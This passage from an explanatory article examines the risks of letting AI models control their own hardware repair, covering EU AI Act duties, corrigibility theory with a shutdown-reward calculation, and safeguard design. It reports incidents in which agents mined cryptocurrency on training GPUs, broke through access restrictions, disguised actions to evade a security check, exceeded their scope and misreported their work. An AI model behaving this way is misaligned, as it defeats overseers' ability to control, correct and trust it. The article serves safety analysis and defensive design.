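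The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. An operator could therefore let a high-risk controller make routine repairs by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In those cases, with some exceptions, two people have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

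This means a fast repair can be lawful, but not every one is. A stop button is useless if a repair takes two seconds and can't be reversed. The provider would then need other safeguards, such as limits on what the controller may do or a simple controller that can overrule it. An operator could still choose to require approval for irreversible repairs, and other laws may make it mandatory.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it works. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. NVSentinel keeps audit files for 30 days by default, which would be too short for a high-risk system.

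Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Automatic repair could therefore help a provider comply, as long as the repaired system still performs as the provider has declared. If the system continues learning in use, the provider must also prevent the system's biased outputs from distorting what it learns.

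These duties don't apply yet. In July the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and the new date applies to repair systems in critical digital infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties now take effect on 2 August 2028.

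## Could a capable model misuse control over its own hardware?

Most of the limits described so far guard against a controller that tries to do what its operators want and fails. A capable model could also use its control over hardware for something the operators never intended. No published deployment appears to give a language model control of the chips it runs on, so the evidence for this risk comes from theory and from incidents in other kinds of work.

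An honest mistake and the pursuit of an unintended goal can look identical in a log. Suppose an agent manages a training job due Friday, and an engineer pauses the job on Wednesday. The agent sees no progress and restarts the job on other nodes. If nobody told the agent that the pause was deliberate, it made an honest mistake, and a clear status message should prevent a repeat. But a clearer message won't help if the agent knew the pause was deliberate and restarted the job anyway to meet the deadline.

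Engineers can investigate by repeating the case in a test environment with the pause clearly labelled. If the agent leaves the job alone, it probably misunderstood the pause the first time. If it restarts the job or looks for another way to continue, the problem is what it is trying to achieve.

### Why a limit might look like a fault

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources because both help them reach the goal, even if nobody programs them to desire power or survival. A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It needs computing power to choose its moves, so it develops the subgoal of getting more, and might break into other computers to do so.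 Omohundro also expected such systems to look for useful changes to their own software and physical structure.

Applied to hardware repair, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve a goal.
2. More computing power or longer operation would help with that goal.
3. The system can work out that a particular limit or shutdown stands in the way.
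4. It can take an action that removes the limit or avoids the shutdown.
5. It gives the goal more weight than the limit.

If all five premises hold, the system's best option by its own measure is to get around the limit. Permission to repair hardware makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy, because the commands that let an agent move work off a broken node also let it move work off a node that an engineer is shutting down.

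Any of the premises can be false. For example, an agent told to diagnose one node and then stop gains little from a thousand extra GPUs. The fifth premise is the most uncertain, because developers train models to respect limits, and the argument gives no way to predict how well that training works.

The first premise doesn't hold for a rule-based controller such as NVSentinel, which follows its rules without predicting what an action will achieve. If an engineer blocks its access, it can't look for another way in. A learned policy like the one Dai and colleagues tested predicts results, but it chooses from a fixed list of repairs, so it can't invent a way around its limits.

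Even simple software can undo a shutdown by accident. A program that restarts any process that stops will also restart one that an engineer stopped on purpose. The restart rule is badly written, and rewriting it solves the problem.

### Making a system accept correction

An AI system is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what this requires. A corrigible system should:

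- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off
- avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers
- repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report them
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

Engineers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This becomes harder when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it.

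One apparent solution is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose a repair agent scores 10 for finishing a job, and there is a 30% chance that an engineer will stop it first. If she does, it shuts down and scores c. Its expected score is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × c.

Suppose the agent could also give up one point to disable the stop button. Disabling it would guarantee that the agent finishes and scores 9, which is better than leaving the button alone if c is below about 6.7. A reward c above about 10.2 causes the opposite problem, because the agent would gain by giving up one point, if it could, to behave badly enough to raise the chance of a shutdown to 90%.

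Setting c at 10 removes both incentives, because the agent scores the same whether or not anyone stops it. But this also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. If the button is broken and repairing it would lower the score for the job by 0.1 points, the agent's expected score is 9.93 if it repairs the button and 10 if it doesn't.

Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their conditions. They also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because a system that gains from deceiving people will search for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi (2026) still uses their conditions as a starting point, and regards corrigibility as a more neutral aim than specifying everything people value.

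Today's language models don't maximise a fixed formula like the one above. The calculation shows how an incentive to resist shutdown can arise, but it can't predict what a particular model will do.

### A training agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports the clearest case of diverted computing power. It describes the training of ROME, an Alibaba model that writes software and uses tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at times when the agent was running code.

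The logs showed that the agent had taken the steps that led to the violations. It had tried to reach other parts of the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

The agent wasn't repairing hardware, and the mining fits Omohundro's argument less well than it first appears to. Mining took computing power away from training, and the paper doesn't show that the agent had any use for the proceeds. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But the agent may have reproduced commands from its training data, or run someone else's code without detecting the mining software in it. The paper doesn't report how many episodes involved mining or how much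 GPU time it used, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions that came with the task said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions.

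The conflicting instructions explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to get there. In another case, a security check stopped the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions. The model disguised what it was doing and stated in its reasoning that it wanted to avoid the check, which an honest misunderstanding can't explain.

Two smaller incidents were closer to hardware repair. They occurred when OpenAI replayed earlier situations to test new safeguards.

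- Missing resource: the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It then logged in to other machines belonging to the same user, and tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- Stuck processes: the model's commands stopped responding, so it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

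The new monitoring missed both incidents, which OpenAI judged low in severity. Clumsy troubleshooting explains them at least as well as an attempt to gain resources. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember made them follow their instructions for longer. Some of the other misbehaviour may therefore have occurred because the models forgot their instructions.

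### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it inaccurately reported what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used outside tools and services without permission.

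None of these reports mentions hardware repair or gives a rate for the failures. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests another explanation. The model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. A model that has learned to persist may exceed a limit without having a goal of gaining resources or surviving. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

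More capable models don't always behave worse in this respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

### Do these models want to survive?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fits the resource argument more closely. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into parts of the company's own systems, either to cheat on tests or to gain more freedom of movement. Like computing power, freedom of movement is useful for many goals. But the agents weren't repairing hardware either, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging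 Face* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: OpenAI gave powerful agents plenty of time and money to solve an impossible task.

In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The press summaries of OpenAI's report support only the narrower claim that agents broke into and tampered with some company systems.

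Other evidence suggests that the models mostly act to complete their assigned task. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI employee reported in March 2026 that the company had seen no sign of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or at most one in 10,000, raised a moderate alert, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No session reached the highest severity.

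That record is less reassuring for newer models. It predates OpenAI's account of its long-running model and the company's later finding that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to.

People can also blame AI too readily. After the Microsoft outage described earlier and several others that month, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to technical problems instead.

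### Better instructions and narrower permissions

If poor task specification caused these incidents, clearer instructions should prevent many of them. OpenAI partly shares this view. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes a passage saying that agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and that OpenAI is training them to do so.

This would help a repair agent, which will often face a fault it can't fix. But an operator can't list every limit in advance, and the model that disguised its actions had already detected that a check was blocking it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, calls this kind of behaviour "the most classic alignment failure of all". He warns that correcting each incident separately could leave the underlying problem in place while the models get better at escaping. A model with no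 long-term goals could also ignore a shutdown to finish its current task.

Narrow permissions are a stronger safeguard because they remove the fourth premise. If an agent can't move its own workload or change its quota, its reasons for wanting to do so matter much less. Soares and colleagues would object that a system smarter than people might get around limits that seem secure, so it is unwise to build a system that wants to resist and then rely on restraining it. Their objection is strongest for very capable systems with broad freedom. A repair agent needs only a few commands, so its operator can remove most of the opportunity for misuse now, without first solving corrigibility.

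However, permissions work only if the software enforces them correctly. ROME and OpenAI's model both acted outside the environments meant to contain them. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their own incidents to test environments that someone had left connected to the internet by mistake.

### Requesting is separate from granting

The safest arrangement is to let the model report faults and request resources while a separate system decides whether to grant them. The model should never be able to treat a shutdown, a quota or monitoring as a fault to repair.

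Suppose a model reports that node 12 is faulty and asks for a spare. The granting system can be ordinary software with fixed rules, running on other machines with credentials that the model can't read. It checks that:

1. a health monitor that the model can't alter also shows a problem with node 12
2. nobody has paused or stopped the job
3. the job would stay within its quota
4. the job hasn't used up its replacements for the hour.

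If the request passes, the granting system takes node 12 away and then assigns the spare. These checks take little time, so routine repairs stay fast. If the monitor shows nothing wrong, as often happens with silent data corruption, the system can run the same work on another machine or ask an engineer.

The granting system must take back the node reported as faulty before it grants a replacement. Otherwise, a job with 64 nodes that reported one fault an hour could hold 88 after a day, even though each request looked reasonable. OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its long-running model, whose individual steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence produced an outcome its users wouldn't have approved. The granting system needs to track each job's total nodes as well as individual requests.

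When an engineer stops a job, the cluster should record that a person stopped it, and the granting system should refuse requests from that job until a person restarts it. The model can ask for a larger quota or report a broken monitor, but someone else should repair the monitor. This rule is stricter than Soares and colleagues' conditions, which would let the system repair a broken shutdown button. A model with enough access to repair a button can usually disable it too. For the same reason, someone other than the model should repair the stop controls and protected logs described earlier.

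*Let It Flow* similarly requires an agent to stay within the limits people set and to take no irreversible action without explicit authorisation. The researchers try to teach this by training the model on examples of safe behaviour. A granting system can enforce the limits even when that training fails.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement with a language-model agent in an accelerator cluster. A bug in the granting system could block urgent repairs during an outage, so engineers need a way to make repairs by hand. The model could also persuade a person to raise its quota. A quota limits how many chips a job holds, but not what the job does with them. ROME, for example, did its mining on GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to its training.
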